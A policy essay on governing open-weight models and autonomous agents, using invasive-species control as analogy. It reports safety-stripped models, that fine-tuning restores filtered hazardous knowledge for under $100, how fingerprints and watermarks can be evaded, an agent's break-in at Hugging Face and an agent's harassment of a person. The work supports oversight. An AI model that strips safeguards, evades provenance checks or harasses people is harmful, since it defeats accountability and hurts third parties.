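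Sites that host models scan uploads for malicious code but seldom test how the models behave. About a third of popular models made from another model don't name the original. Several companies can check an agent that uses a commercial model and a rented server, but hardly anyone can check one that uses a downloaded model and a home computer until it visits somebody's website.

### What host sites check

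Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan uploads for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scan protects the person who downloads the file but not anyone that person might use the model to harm, because a safety-modified model usually contains no malicious code, even if it will readily write malicious code when asked.

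Hugging Face's rules cover more than its scans do. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that people will use a model to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove models and suspend accounts. But *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. In July, more than 6,500 models had carried tags such as "uncensored".

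A keyword search is enough to find models that no longer refuse requests, so detection can't be the main obstacle. The company may not think these models break its rules. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, reproduce its policy at the time, which banned malware and content promoting weapons development but didn't mention such models.

Gorwa and Veale also describe how unprepared host sites were for such decisions. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, used it to post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no policy for this. The company's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the public demo. Staff later blocked it completely because they couldn't find a licence or access control that would limit it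 to research.

Some checks depend on self-reporting. In 2023, Civitai promised human review of new images from any model marked as showing a real person or a minor, but the uploader decided whether to mark it. Hugging Face lets a model's owner require contact details from downloaders, but doesn't verify them. Gorwa and Veale suggest that this may be "friction theatre". It also identifies the wrong people for overseeing uploads, because it gives the uploader information about downloaders without telling the public anything about the uploader.

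A host could verify uploaders fairly easily if it concentrated on the accounts with the most downloads. Twenty accounts received 86% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's count of safety-modified language models, so twenty identity checks would have covered most of those downloads. Some of these uploaders would presumably leave rather than give their names.

Host sites have more control over models that run on their own servers. Hugging Face's "Spaces" let visitors use a model through a web browser. A letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites tests of nearly 500 Spaces by the research group AI Forensics. Only 3% showed signs of checking their output, and none checked what users asked for. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them as sexual. Of the requests these received, 73% were sexual, and more than 80% of those sought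 to undress or otherwise sexualise someone.

Hugging Face has reportedly said that it lacks the technical means to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. That may be true, since thousands of people write the programs in different ways. But a host could test its most popular tools every day. AI Forensics tried nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces with a photograph and a six-word request, and found that seven would undress a woman. Repeating that test would be almost as quick as checking a ballast tank with a salinity meter, and it would measure the harm directly.

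Inspecting uploads can also put the host at risk. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems (Gil, 2026). The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the company's data-processing software. A host that opens and runs more uploaded files needs to isolate them from the rest of its systems.

### Australia's duties for hosts

Gorwa and Veale found that model-hosting sites fell into a gap between laws on online platforms and laws on AI. Australia has since closed part of that gap with eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which covers the most serious illegal material and applies to "model distribution platforms" as well as ordinary websites.

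In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms worldwide after warnings that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material. That change introduced the duty on uploaders to reduce risks beforehand. If Hugging Face learns that someone has broken the new terms, it must enforce them or risk a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. This gives the company a strong reason to answer complaints but a weaker one to look for violations. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) adds measures for other restricted material, such as pornography, but does not require these platforms to assess their risks.

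Hosts can also dispute whether the rules cover them. In a submission included in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub argued that it isn't a model distribution platform because it blocks files larger than 100 mebibytes and most models are far bigger. That argument is reasonable for language models, but many of the add-on files that let an image model reproduce someone's face are below the limit.

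### How good the records of descent are

Hugging Face has a field where uploaders can name a model's parent, which is the nearest thing a model has to a ship's ballast record book. Good records would let a host find every descendant of a faulty model, or decide which uploads to test first. But the field is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, mapped 1.82 million models and checked a sample of 378 popular text-generation models by hand. In that sample, 363 models (96%) had missing or incorrect information in at least one of five fields. The 96% applies only to that sample, and two of the fields account for most of it.

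| Field | Models that left it empty |
|---|---|
| Performance results | 82.8% |
| Training data, where the model needed any | 76.8% |
| Prompt template, where the model uses one | 33.8% |
| Parent model, where there is one | 31.5% |
| Licence | 28.3% |

The records of descent are better than the 96% suggests, and most of the errors are omissions. The relationship was wrong for only five of the 177 models with a listed parent, while 79 of the 201 models with no listed parent did have one. However, people with something to hide may behave differently from the makers of popular models.

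The share of models with a listed parent is far lower across the whole site. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models and found a base model listed for 29.6% and training data listed for 7.1%. Many models without a listed parent may not have one, like 122 of the 201 models in Chen and colleagues' sample.

Requiring more paperwork might not help. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to generate standard inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every required field was complete, because those fields cover little more than identification, but information about limitations and safety risks was often missing. An inventory with every required field filled in is therefore a weak guarantee, like a ship's valid ballast certificate.

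A host could fill some of the gaps itself. Most language models on Hugging Face come with a configuration file, which software needs to load them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) used the settings in these files and the tags on each model's page to infer missing information, and identified the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time. A host could suggest such entries during an upload to save hobbyists the work, but the settings don't show whether someone has removed a model's safeguards.

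### Checking descent from the weights

Bin Adil and Aamir's program compares the weights themselves. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that may take up 15 gigabytes, always from the same positions, and compares them with stored samples from 37 base models. One of its measures is the cosine similarity between two lists of weights, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A quantized copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. So this method can recognise the repackaged copies that a hash misses.

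Reordering the rows or columns of a grid of weights would defeat the cosine measure, so the program also compares the grid's singular values, which reordering doesn't change. Singular values describe how strongly the grid stretches its inputs. Bin Adil and Aamir still don't claim that the program can withstand a determined attempt to fool it.

In a test on 15 real models, the program found the right parent for all 13 that had one on its list, and made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. Zero errors in 107 comparisons is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%. Chen and colleagues counted about 27,000 new models a week on Hugging Face in spring 2025. At a 2.8% error rate, comparing each new model with just one base model would produce about 760 false matches a week. The true rate may be much lower, but this evidence doesn't justify deleting models automatically.

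Even a correct match has limited meaning. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which presents a similar method, notes that the method can't show which of two models came first or who owns either. Neither method can detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate another one's answers. And a match with Qwen doesn't show whether a hobbyist removed the model's safeguards or only trained it to write recipes. Knowing a model's descent is most useful for choosing which models to test.

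### China's filing system

China already makes companies pass a check before they offer some AI services to the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials review the company's test results before they accept the filing. Companies that build an app on an already filed model can use a simpler registration with local officials.

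A technical standard issued in 2024 requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer. Without the second requirement, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

By the end of 2024, China's regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered another 105 apps. The national total rose by 44 to 346 in the first three months of 2025, while Hugging Face was receiving about 27,000 new models a week. The process therefore works for companies with products to launch, but it would need to be thousands of times faster to cover hobbyists' uploads.

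Özcan and colleagues note that the Measures apply to both open and closed models but focus on matters such as content control. Many of the questions a service must refuse are political, so a high score isn't good evidence that the service would refuse to help a criminal. The duty falls on those who offer a service to the public in mainland China, so someone who only publishes a file of weights, or runs a downloaded model at home, is largely outside the system.

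### A discharge standard for models

A limit on the share of harmful requests a modified language model carries out would be the equivalent of a limit on living organisms. A host could draw 20 harmful requests at random from a secret collection and fail any model that complies with more than half. Sokhansanj's compliance figures show how this might work.

| Model | Average compliance | Chance of failing the test |
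|---|---|---|
| Typical modified model | 80% | 99.7% |
| Typical unmodified model | 19% | 0.04% |
| DeepSeek's unmodified model | 39% | 11% |

With 100 requests, the chance that the DeepSeek model would fail drops to about 1%. Someone would have to keep the collection secret and keep adding to it so that uploaders couldn't train models to pass. Image models need a different measure, such as whether a model will undress a person in a photograph. Only authorised bodies could legally test some of these models for child abuse images.

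The host should run the routine tests because it already has the files. But it benefits from popular models, so an independent laboratory should retest a random sample of the models that pass and publish the results. Unlike a ballast survey, the retest could come without warning, since the laboratory can simply download the model.

Testing every upload with 100 requests would mean collecting about 2.7 million answers a week. A host could reduce this number by testing a model only once it reached 100 downloads, or immediately if the uploader's earlier models had failed. Only about 3% of the models on Hugging Face have more than 100 downloads, by Erfan and colleagues' figures. The first hundred people would still get an untested model, so this rule would reduce casual misuse without preventing establishment. The host could still give verified researchers access to models that failed.

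### Identifiers and signed requests for agents

A host can test a model before anyone downloads it, but an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and on what it encounters online. Most checks on agents therefore have to happen while they are running. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving agents identifiers. The company that deploys an agent would assign an identifier to each running copy, and the agent would attach it to its messages and requests. Anyone who received the identifier could look up which model the agent used and whom to contact about it. If the agent misbehaved, they could report the identifier, and the company could find and stop that copy. The company could keep the operator's name private unless a court asked for it.

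A plain number would be easy to forge, because another agent could copy it. A draft internet standard called Web Bot Auth deals with this by using digital signatures:

1. The company behind an agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent contacts another website, the company's software uses the private key to sign part of the request, including that website's name and an expiry time.
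3. The website looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature, which only someone with the private key could have made.
4. The website then admits the agent, limits what it can do, or turns it away.

Including the website's name and an expiry time prevents someone from reusing the signature on another site or much later. Without signatures, websites often rely on the name a bot gives, which anyone can type. But a valid signature identifies only the holder of the key, usually a company with many customers. It doesn't identify the customer or show that the agent will behave well.

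OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in July 2025. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and Amazon's cloud business can both check such signatures. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the subject the same year. Visa announced a related system in October 2025 that lets shops confirm that an agent is buying for a real cardholder. All of these measures are voluntary.

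NIST, the American standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, limit what they can do, and link their actions to a responsible person. That work mainly concerns companies that use agents in their own business, so it would help less with a hobbyist who leaves one running at home.

Existing disclosure laws are narrow. Since 2019, California has banned people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Neither purpose fits the agent MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers, including those of free software, to design systems that interact with people to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. Neither law requires operators to register their agents.

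### Checks by cloud, payment and model companies

Many agents run on computers rented from cloud companies. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making these companies verify their foreign customers. A company would collect a customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and check that the customer was real. It would have to decide how to handle customers it couldn't verify, for example by refusing to open an account, and it would keep the records in case of an investigation.

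These records would make tracing easier. A website can see the internet address an agent connects from, which identifies the cloud company, and that company can find the customer who was renting the server. But the proposal covered only foreigners and mainly targeted hacking and the training of large models. A small server running one agent looks like millions of others, so the cloud company would usually learn of a problem only when someone complained.

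A payment company knows who pays for an agent's server and model, unless the customer uses cryptocurrency or an anonymous prepaid card. It can't see what the agent is doing. The payment firms that pressured Civitai could look at its public pages, but an agent's operator may not have any.

The company that supplies the model is in a much better position, because the agent's instructions and replies pass through its computers. It can look for signs of abuse and suspend the account. Companies could also warn one another about suspended customers, to stop operators like MJ Rathbun's from switching suppliers. But a mistake by one company might then lock an innocent person out of all of them.

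### Two agents compared

Suppose two people each leave an agent running, and both agents start posting abusive messages on code-sharing sites. One agent uses a commercial model and a rented server, while the other uses a downloaded safety-modified model on a home computer.

| Inspection point | Commercial model, rented server | Downloaded model, home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Can detect abuse and suspend the account | None |
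| Cloud company | Can identify the customer and stop the server | None |
| Payment company | Knows who pays for the model and server | None, unless the agent buys something |
| Websites the agent visits | Can close its accounts and complain to the other companies | Can close its accounts |

The site hosting a model can't know what people who download it will use it for. The operator's internet provider knows the household's name and address but normally can't read encrypted traffic. It would probably want a court order before giving the name to a volunteer with a complaint.

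If each of the four points had a 40% chance of stopping a harmful agent, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would stop the first agent is

1 − (1 − 0.4)^4 = 87%

The second agent passes through one inspection point, so its chance of being stopped is 40%. The 40% figure is invented, and treating the checks as independent is too optimistic, because the companies may all be waiting for the same complaint. But the comparison shows why it is worth having several imperfect checks, and how much an operator lowers the chance of being stopped by running everything at home.

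Signed requests do little about the second agent, because it doesn't sign its requests and its traffic comes from an ordinary household connection, like a person's. A website could turn away every visitor without a signature, but that would exclude people too, unless it asked them to prove that they are human. So signatures mainly help well-behaved agents get in, and they put pressure on other agents only if websites make access harder for visitors who can't identify themselves.

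A discharge standard for agents would measure what they do to other people's systems. It could limit how many messages an agent sends to strangers or how many accounts it opens, and require it to stop within minutes of a request from a website or the agent's operator. Makers of agent software could test for this on mock websites before releasing a new version. But an operator can change the model or its instructions afterward, so passing the test, like type approval for a ballast system, would show little about how the agent behaves in use.

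Real websites would have to supply the rest of the evidence. For the first agent, the model supplier could combine the websites' complaints with its own records to measure how often agents on its service ignore an instruction to stop. For the second, only the websites could measure anything, and each would see only the activity on its own site.

### Privacy, volunteers and gatekeepers

Identity checks affect many harmless people to reach a few. Some have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a researcher who publishes evidence against a former employer, or a hobbyist who makes legal but embarrassing models. *Training Leaves Traces* acknowledges that even comparing weights could expose links that developers reasonably expected to keep private. A company could let people use pseudonyms in public while it keeps their real names, but it may be hacked, as Hugging Face was. Collecting fewer names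 would limit what thieves could steal, which favours asking for identification only from accounts whose models reach a large audience, or from operators who want to run agents at scale.

Checks also create work for people who aren't paid for it. The volunteers who maintain free software already deal with unwanted contributions from agents, and few have time to verify digital signatures. GitHub and similar sites could do that for them. Small host sites would also struggle to test models, but exempting them would give uploaders of banned models an obvious place to put them. It would be better to base the duty to test on a model's downloads than on the host's size, and to let small sites accept test results from elsewhere.

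The objection about power is harder to answer. In August 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff said it broke the licence of its underlying software, which banned political use. Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether officials had been involved. Hugging Face at first blacked out part of its public record of the removal request, and after press reports said the rightsholder had made the request. A site that can remove dangerous models within hours can remove satire just as fast. Nvidia's move to buy Hugging Face would also put the largest host under the control of the company that sells most AI chips.

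Governments can limit this power by writing narrow rules and requiring hosts to publish each removal and the reason for it. People also need a realistic way to appeal. In 2020, GitHub removed a popular tool for downloading videos after the American record industry complained, then restored it after a public outcry and legal advice. It also set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight similar complaints. Hobbyists whose models wrongly fail a test would need similar help, since few could afford a lawyer.

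## Sterile stock, tags and removal after release

Governments also have rules for releases they can't or don't want to prevent. They let people stock ponds with sterile fish, require owners to microchip dangerous reptiles, and pay hunters to catch escaped animals. The American trade in sterile grass carp seems to be nearly free of fertile fish, yet grass carp are breeding in a river that feeds Lake Erie. Hunters have removed more than 23,000 pythons from Florida since 2000 without coming close to eradicating them.

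Leaving hazardous material out of an AI model's training data is the nearest thing to sterilising the model. This makes a dangerous ability harder to restore, though researchers have estimated the computing cost of doing so at less than $100. Removal works for agents, which somebody can usually switch off, but much less well for models that people have already copied.

### How producers certify a sterile carp

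Americans imported grass carp, a plant-eating fish from Asia, in the early 1960s to control water weeds. The fish have since spread to 45 states and can strip a lake of plants that native fish and birds need. According to *Movement ecology of diploid and triploid grass carp*, where the carp can't reproduce, the damage should last only as long as the fish live. Many states therefore allow only triploid carp, which are sterile because they have three sets of chromosomes instead of two.

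Producers make triploids by treating the eggs. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service explains that the extra DNA causes errors in reproduction, which leave the fish functionally sterile. The treatment can fail, and a fertile carp looks just like a sterile one. But the nuclei of a triploid's blood cells are larger, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Inspection Program* relies on that difference:

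1. The producer tests blood from every fish with an electronic particle counter and removes any fertile ones.
2. A federal inspector watches the producer retest 120 fish, chosen at random from a lot of up to 6,000.
3. If even one of the 120 is fertile, the lot fails and the producer must test every fish again.
4. If the lot passes, the producer has six days to sell the fish under certificate. Any left over need a new inspection.

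The producer pays 36 cents for each certified fish shipped, or $2,160 for a full lot. Taxpayers used to cover the cost. In January 1995 the Service announced that it could no longer afford the programme. U.S. *Senate Report 104-51* states that the programme had cost just over $70,000 the year before and involved more than 550 inspections a year. Congress authorised fees in November 1995.

A sample of 120 fish is likely to reveal fertile fish in a badly sorted lot but may miss them in a nearly clean one. If a fraction f of the lot is fertile, the chance that the sample contains no fertile fish is about (1 − f)^120.

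| Fertile fish in a lot of 6,000 | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.25%) | 74% |
| 60 (1%) | 30% |
| 150 (2.5%) | 5% |

The 0.25% in the first row is the particle counter's error rate when checked against a more accurate DNA test, according to *Invasive Asian Carps in North America*. Some of those errors may have been sterile fish misclassified as fertile, so 15 may be too high. But the inspector's retest uses the same machine, so it may repeat the same errors. The same work found that some triploid males appeared to produce functional sperm, so even a correct certificate does not quite guarantee sterility.

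### Fertile carp in Lake Erie

Every state and province on Lake Erie either bans grass carp or admits only certified triploids. But most of the carp that scientists have caught and tested there are fertile. *First evidence of grass carp recruitment in the Great Lakes Basin* (2013) examined four young fish from the Sandusky River in Ohio. At least two were fertile, and chemical traces in the fish helped show that all four had probably hatched in the river rather than on a fish farm. Researchers found the first fertilised eggs in 2015, according to *On the importance of ichthyoplankton monitoring for invasive grass carp control* (2026).

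One possible explanation was that fertile fish were passing certification. To check, undercover wildlife officers bought 1,200 certified carp from 16 distributors in 2015 and 2016. Kinter, Jenkins and Tyson (2018), in *Assessing the risk of diploid grass carp Ctenopharyngodon idella*, reported that none was fertile. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 400, and a few fertile fish could have started the breeding. But a rate that low can't directly explain why most of the carp tested in the lake are fertile. The paper lists other possible sources: illegal imports, fish that swam in from states where fertile carp are legal, and descendants of carp stocked before Ohio required triploids in 1988.

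The rules did little to prevent such leaks. MICRA's *The use of Grass Carp in the United States* (2015), a review for a partnership of state fisheries agencies, found that seven states, each bordering at least two stricter ones, still allowed people to stock fertile carp. The federal programme had no authority over a shipment once an inspector had issued the certificate, and states said they lacked the staff and equipment to test fish on arrival. The trade also could not eliminate fertile carp, because producers need them to breed the sterile ones.

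### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned from a huge collection of text. They train it to refuse certain requests, or try to suppress what it knows about a subject. Much of the knowledge stays in the weights, and a little further training can bring it back. With data filtering, developers instead remove hazardous material before training, so the model never learns it.

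In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents that might contain hazardous biology. The strictest filter used a keyword search and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. In another version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

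The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about hazardous biology, scoring no better than chance in one format, but did about as well on general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards.

The researchers also trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge afterward, while the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. A careless hobbyist who fine-tunes a filtered model for some harmless purpose is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by mistake.

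Filtering is much weaker against people who want to restore the knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with the right skills and data could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that 10,000 steps isn't very much, but thought good data might be hard to obtain. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of obtaining data would hold back a serious attacker.

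Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities largely intact. The effect was stronger in larger models. Further training restored the lost performance for at most about $80. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect very large models better, but the largest in the study had only 3 billion parameters.

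Developers' claims about such safeguards need independent checks. *TamperBench* (2026), which offers a standard set of tests, notes that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defences resist only several hundred. Similarly, ballast systems passed their approval tests and then failed on working ships.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of the training text, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds it more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A chatbot modified to remove its safeguards would still comply with any request, but it would know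 less about the filtered subjects if its parent model was trained on filtered text. It could still use hazardous information from a web search, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could find the same information without the chatbot.

Image models are a more hopeful case, because few people restored the ability that Stability AI filtered out of version 2 of Stable Diffusion. But reliably removing nudification from models, with safeguards that survive later fine-tuning, is still listed as a research goal in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

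A sterile carp can't reproduce, but people can copy a filtered model as easily as any other model. Filtering makes each copy less dangerous without reducing the number of copies. Once one person has restored the missing ability, everyone else can download the result. If that person spends $100 and 1,000 people download the model, the cost is ten cents per user. Host sites would therefore still need to test uploads.

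Filtering does share one advantage with sterilising carp, which is that a few producers, such as Alibaba, can do it for everyone downstream. But a major developer that didn't filter would be like the seven states that allowed fertile carp, and older unfiltered models would remain available even if every major developer filtered.

### Microchips and marked weights

In 2008, Florida began requiring owners of several large reptiles, including Burmese pythons, to buy an annual licence and have the bigger animals microchipped. An officer who catches a snake can scan its chip to identify the registered owner. By 2008, however, biologists had known for eight years that pythons were breeding in the Everglades, and a snake that hatches in the wild has no chip. Stone and Stone regret that Florida didn't require owners to tag and sterilise captive pythons before then.

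A developer can similarly hide a mark in a model's weights, usually by adjusting the training so that certain weights encode a secret message. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues did this with image-recognition networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The message survived fine-tuning and remained complete after they removed 65% of the network's parameters. A developer can also train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, which makes it possible to check a model without seeing its weights. Both methods identify the model itself, unlike watermarks in AI-generated pictures or text, which identify what a model has produced.

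A mark improves on the weight comparisons described in the last section because its designer can set the rate of false matches. Suppose the mark consists of 64 bits, and a checker accepts a model if at least 54 are correct, to allow for damage from fine-tuning. An unrelated model would pass by chance about once in 100 million tries, so a check of all two million models on Hugging Face would have about a 2% chance of producing any false matches.

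Missed matches are a bigger problem. *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of published schemes against many kinds of modification and found that none was robust in practice. Marks are therefore most useful for tracing models that nobody has tried to disguise.

A mark also usually identifies the wrong party. If Alibaba marked Qwen, the mark would show that a safety-modified model came from Qwen, but not who had modified it. To identify the modifier, Alibaba would have to give each downloader a differently marked copy and record who received it. This is feasible for a model shared with a hundred laboratories. It would achieve little for a public model, because most hobbyists could download a reposted copy, and its mark would lead to the reposter.

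### What python hunters achieve

Since 2017, Florida has paid hunters to remove pythons. According to Stone and Stone, hunters receive an hourly wage, plus $50 for a snake of about four feet, usually $25 for each extra foot, and $200 for destroying an active nest. Only hunters selected by the regional water authority can earn this money.

The state also holds a yearly contest open to the public. In 2013, about 1,600 people entered and caught 68 pythons. In 2025, 934 people caught 294 in ten days, a record at the time, and the winner received $10,000. The contest is good publicity, but it accounts for a small share of the 23,000 pythons people have removed.

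Nobody knows how many pythons remain, and much of the Everglades has no roads. In the enclosure experiment, searchers had less than a 1% chance of finding a particular snake on each search. Even at 1%, it would take 69 searches to have a 50% chance of finding it.

To see what it would take just to stop the population from growing, suppose there are 100,000 pythons and the number would rise by 20% a year without hunting. Hunters would then have to remove 20,000 a year, nearly as many as they have removed since 2000. If each snake took 15 hours of work at $15 an hour and earned a $200 bonus, the bill would be

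20,000 × (15 × $15 + $200) = $8.5 million a year

These inputs are guesses, and the state would have to pay every year without getting any closer to eradication.

The number of animals removed is also a poor measure of progress, since it can rise when there are more hunters or more snakes. Teams removing grass carp from Lake Erie have had the same problem since 2018. *Dead giveaway* (2025) examined the carp's death rate instead and found that it was rising, which suggests the removals are having an effect. In southwest Florida, biologists fit male pythons with radio transmitters and follow them to breeding females. This method catches fewer snakes than paid hunters do, but each female removed would have laid dozens of eggs.

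### An eradication that came early

In March 1999, divers found black-striped mussels, a tropical American relative of the zebra mussel, in a marina in Darwin, Australia. A survey about six months earlier had found none. The authorities closed the marina within days, found the mussels in two others, and treated the water with chlorine and copper sulphate. They also traced boats that had recently left. Within about a month the mussels were gone. The response cost roughly A$2.2 million, and the treatment killed nearly everything else in the marinas. The authorities acted quickly, but they were also lucky that all three marinas had lock gates, which kept the mussels in and the chemicals concentrated.

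A host site has a similar opportunity in the first days after an upload. Suppose ten people a day download a harmful model, and each has a 1% chance of later posting a copy elsewhere. If the host deletes the model after three days, 30 people have it, and the chance that at least one reposts it is

1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

After a month, 300 people have it and the chance is 95%. A popular model would reach 300 people within hours. But most uploads attract few users, so quick deletion could prevent many of them from becoming established.

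### Stone and Stone's plan for abandoned machines

Stone and Stone draw on Florida's experience to propose rules for machines, and most of their examples are physical. They imagine a driverless taxi that keeps earning fares and buying electricity after its owner has disappeared, or a robot mower that keeps mowing after its owner has moved away. They concede that such machines aren't yet causing noticeable harm, but argue that Florida was wrong to wait before acting on pythons.

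They would require licences for inventors, for each type of machine, for manufacturers (the "breeders"), and for people who import or own risky machines. Regulators would test each type before it went on sale, as they do with aircraft and medicines. Owners would have to show that they could control a machine and pay for any damage. Each machine would carry a tag linked to its owner, and some would need regular inspections.

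Under the proposal, risky machines might need a kill switch, or parts that wear out so that none could run for a century. Letting a dangerous machine loose could be a crime. The proposal also covers insurance, bonds and strict liability, which would compensate victims but wouldn't stop a machine that was still running.

To check whether someone has abandoned a machine, an agency could tell the registered owner to give the machine an instruction. If the machine didn't obey within a set time, the agency could declare it abandoned. The test might be yearly for a harmless machine and continuous for a dangerous one. Stone and Stone suggest recording the results on a public ledger.

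Licensed hunters, or possibly anyone, could then capture abandoned machines for a reward paid from the owner's licence fee. The state would set the fee according to how hard the machine would be to find and capture, and would hold the money until someone caught the machine. An owner who disposed of the machine properly would get some or all of the fee back. Florida had no such fund when people released their pythons, so the public pays for the hunters.

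### Trying the plan on software

| Proposal | Software agent | Copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Possible for companies that supply agents; hard to enforce against hobbyists | Possible for the few developers of base models |
| Tags | Signed identifiers, if the operator cooperates | Marks in the weights, which modification may erase |
| Proof of control | The operator shows that the agent will stop when told | An uploader controls only their own copy |
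| Kill switch | The server or model company can provide one | None for a copy on someone's own computer |
| Crime of release | Could cover ignoring a warning to stop an agent | Could cover uploads, if someone can identify the uploader |
| Bounty | Could pay for tracing an operator | Could pay for finding public copies |

Proof of control is the most useful of these ideas for agents. A company that supplies the model could pause an agent unless its operator regularly confirmed that they still wanted it to run. A forgotten agent would then run for an average of about three and a half days before stopping if the checks were weekly, or half a day if they were daily. The company wouldn't need to find the operator to stop it. But an operator could automate the confirmations, and a model downloaded to a home computer has no supplier to pause it.

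An operator can control an agent without supervising it carefully. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, was still sending it brief instructions and could have passed a daily check throughout. A proof-of-control rule would therefore stop forgotten agents but not carelessly supervised ones.

A hunter can carry a python away, but someone who breaks into a stranger's computer to stop an agent is probably committing a crime, and may have the wrong computer. It would be safer to reward people who trace an agent and report it to a company that can cut it off. Volunteers already do some of this work without pay.

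Hunters could search host sites for copies of a banned model file, but the hosts could do that more cheaply themselves. Neither could reach copies on private computers. Kill switches also fail there, because people who run a model on their own computers can change the software around it.

### Whether bounties would encourage more releases

A bounty can reward people for producing what it is meant to remove. In 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents for each rat's tail they handed in. Officials later noticed live rats without tails, because people were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. They also found that others were raising rats for the money.

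Florida's python programme isn't very vulnerable to this kind of cheating. A hatchling can grow to about eight feet in a year and would then earn a $150 bonus, but a cheat would have to keep it illegally, feed it for that year and be one of the selected hunters. Modified AI models are far easier to produce. If a government had paid $50 for each safety-modified model reported, an accomplice could have earned $79,650 by reporting the 1,593 models on the largest account in Sokhansanj's study. The account's owner could then have opened another and started again.

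Stone and Stone's funding method would largely prevent this for registered machines. If the owner pays a fee F and the hunter's reward B comes only from that fee, an owner and hunter who cheat together gain at most

B − F

People can't profit by releasing a model or agent and then collecting the reward for finding it, because the reward can't exceed the fee they paid to register it. But the method fails for unregistered models and agents, because there is no fee to fund the reward. These are probably the ones a government would most want people to find. If it paid for those rewards out of taxes, cheating would become profitable again.

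A government could limit rewards to models that were already online when it announced the scheme, but the scheme would then not cover new ones. It could pay only for models with many downloads, but uploaders can inflate download counts with bots. Paying investigators a salary would be simpler, because they would earn nothing extra when more models appeared.
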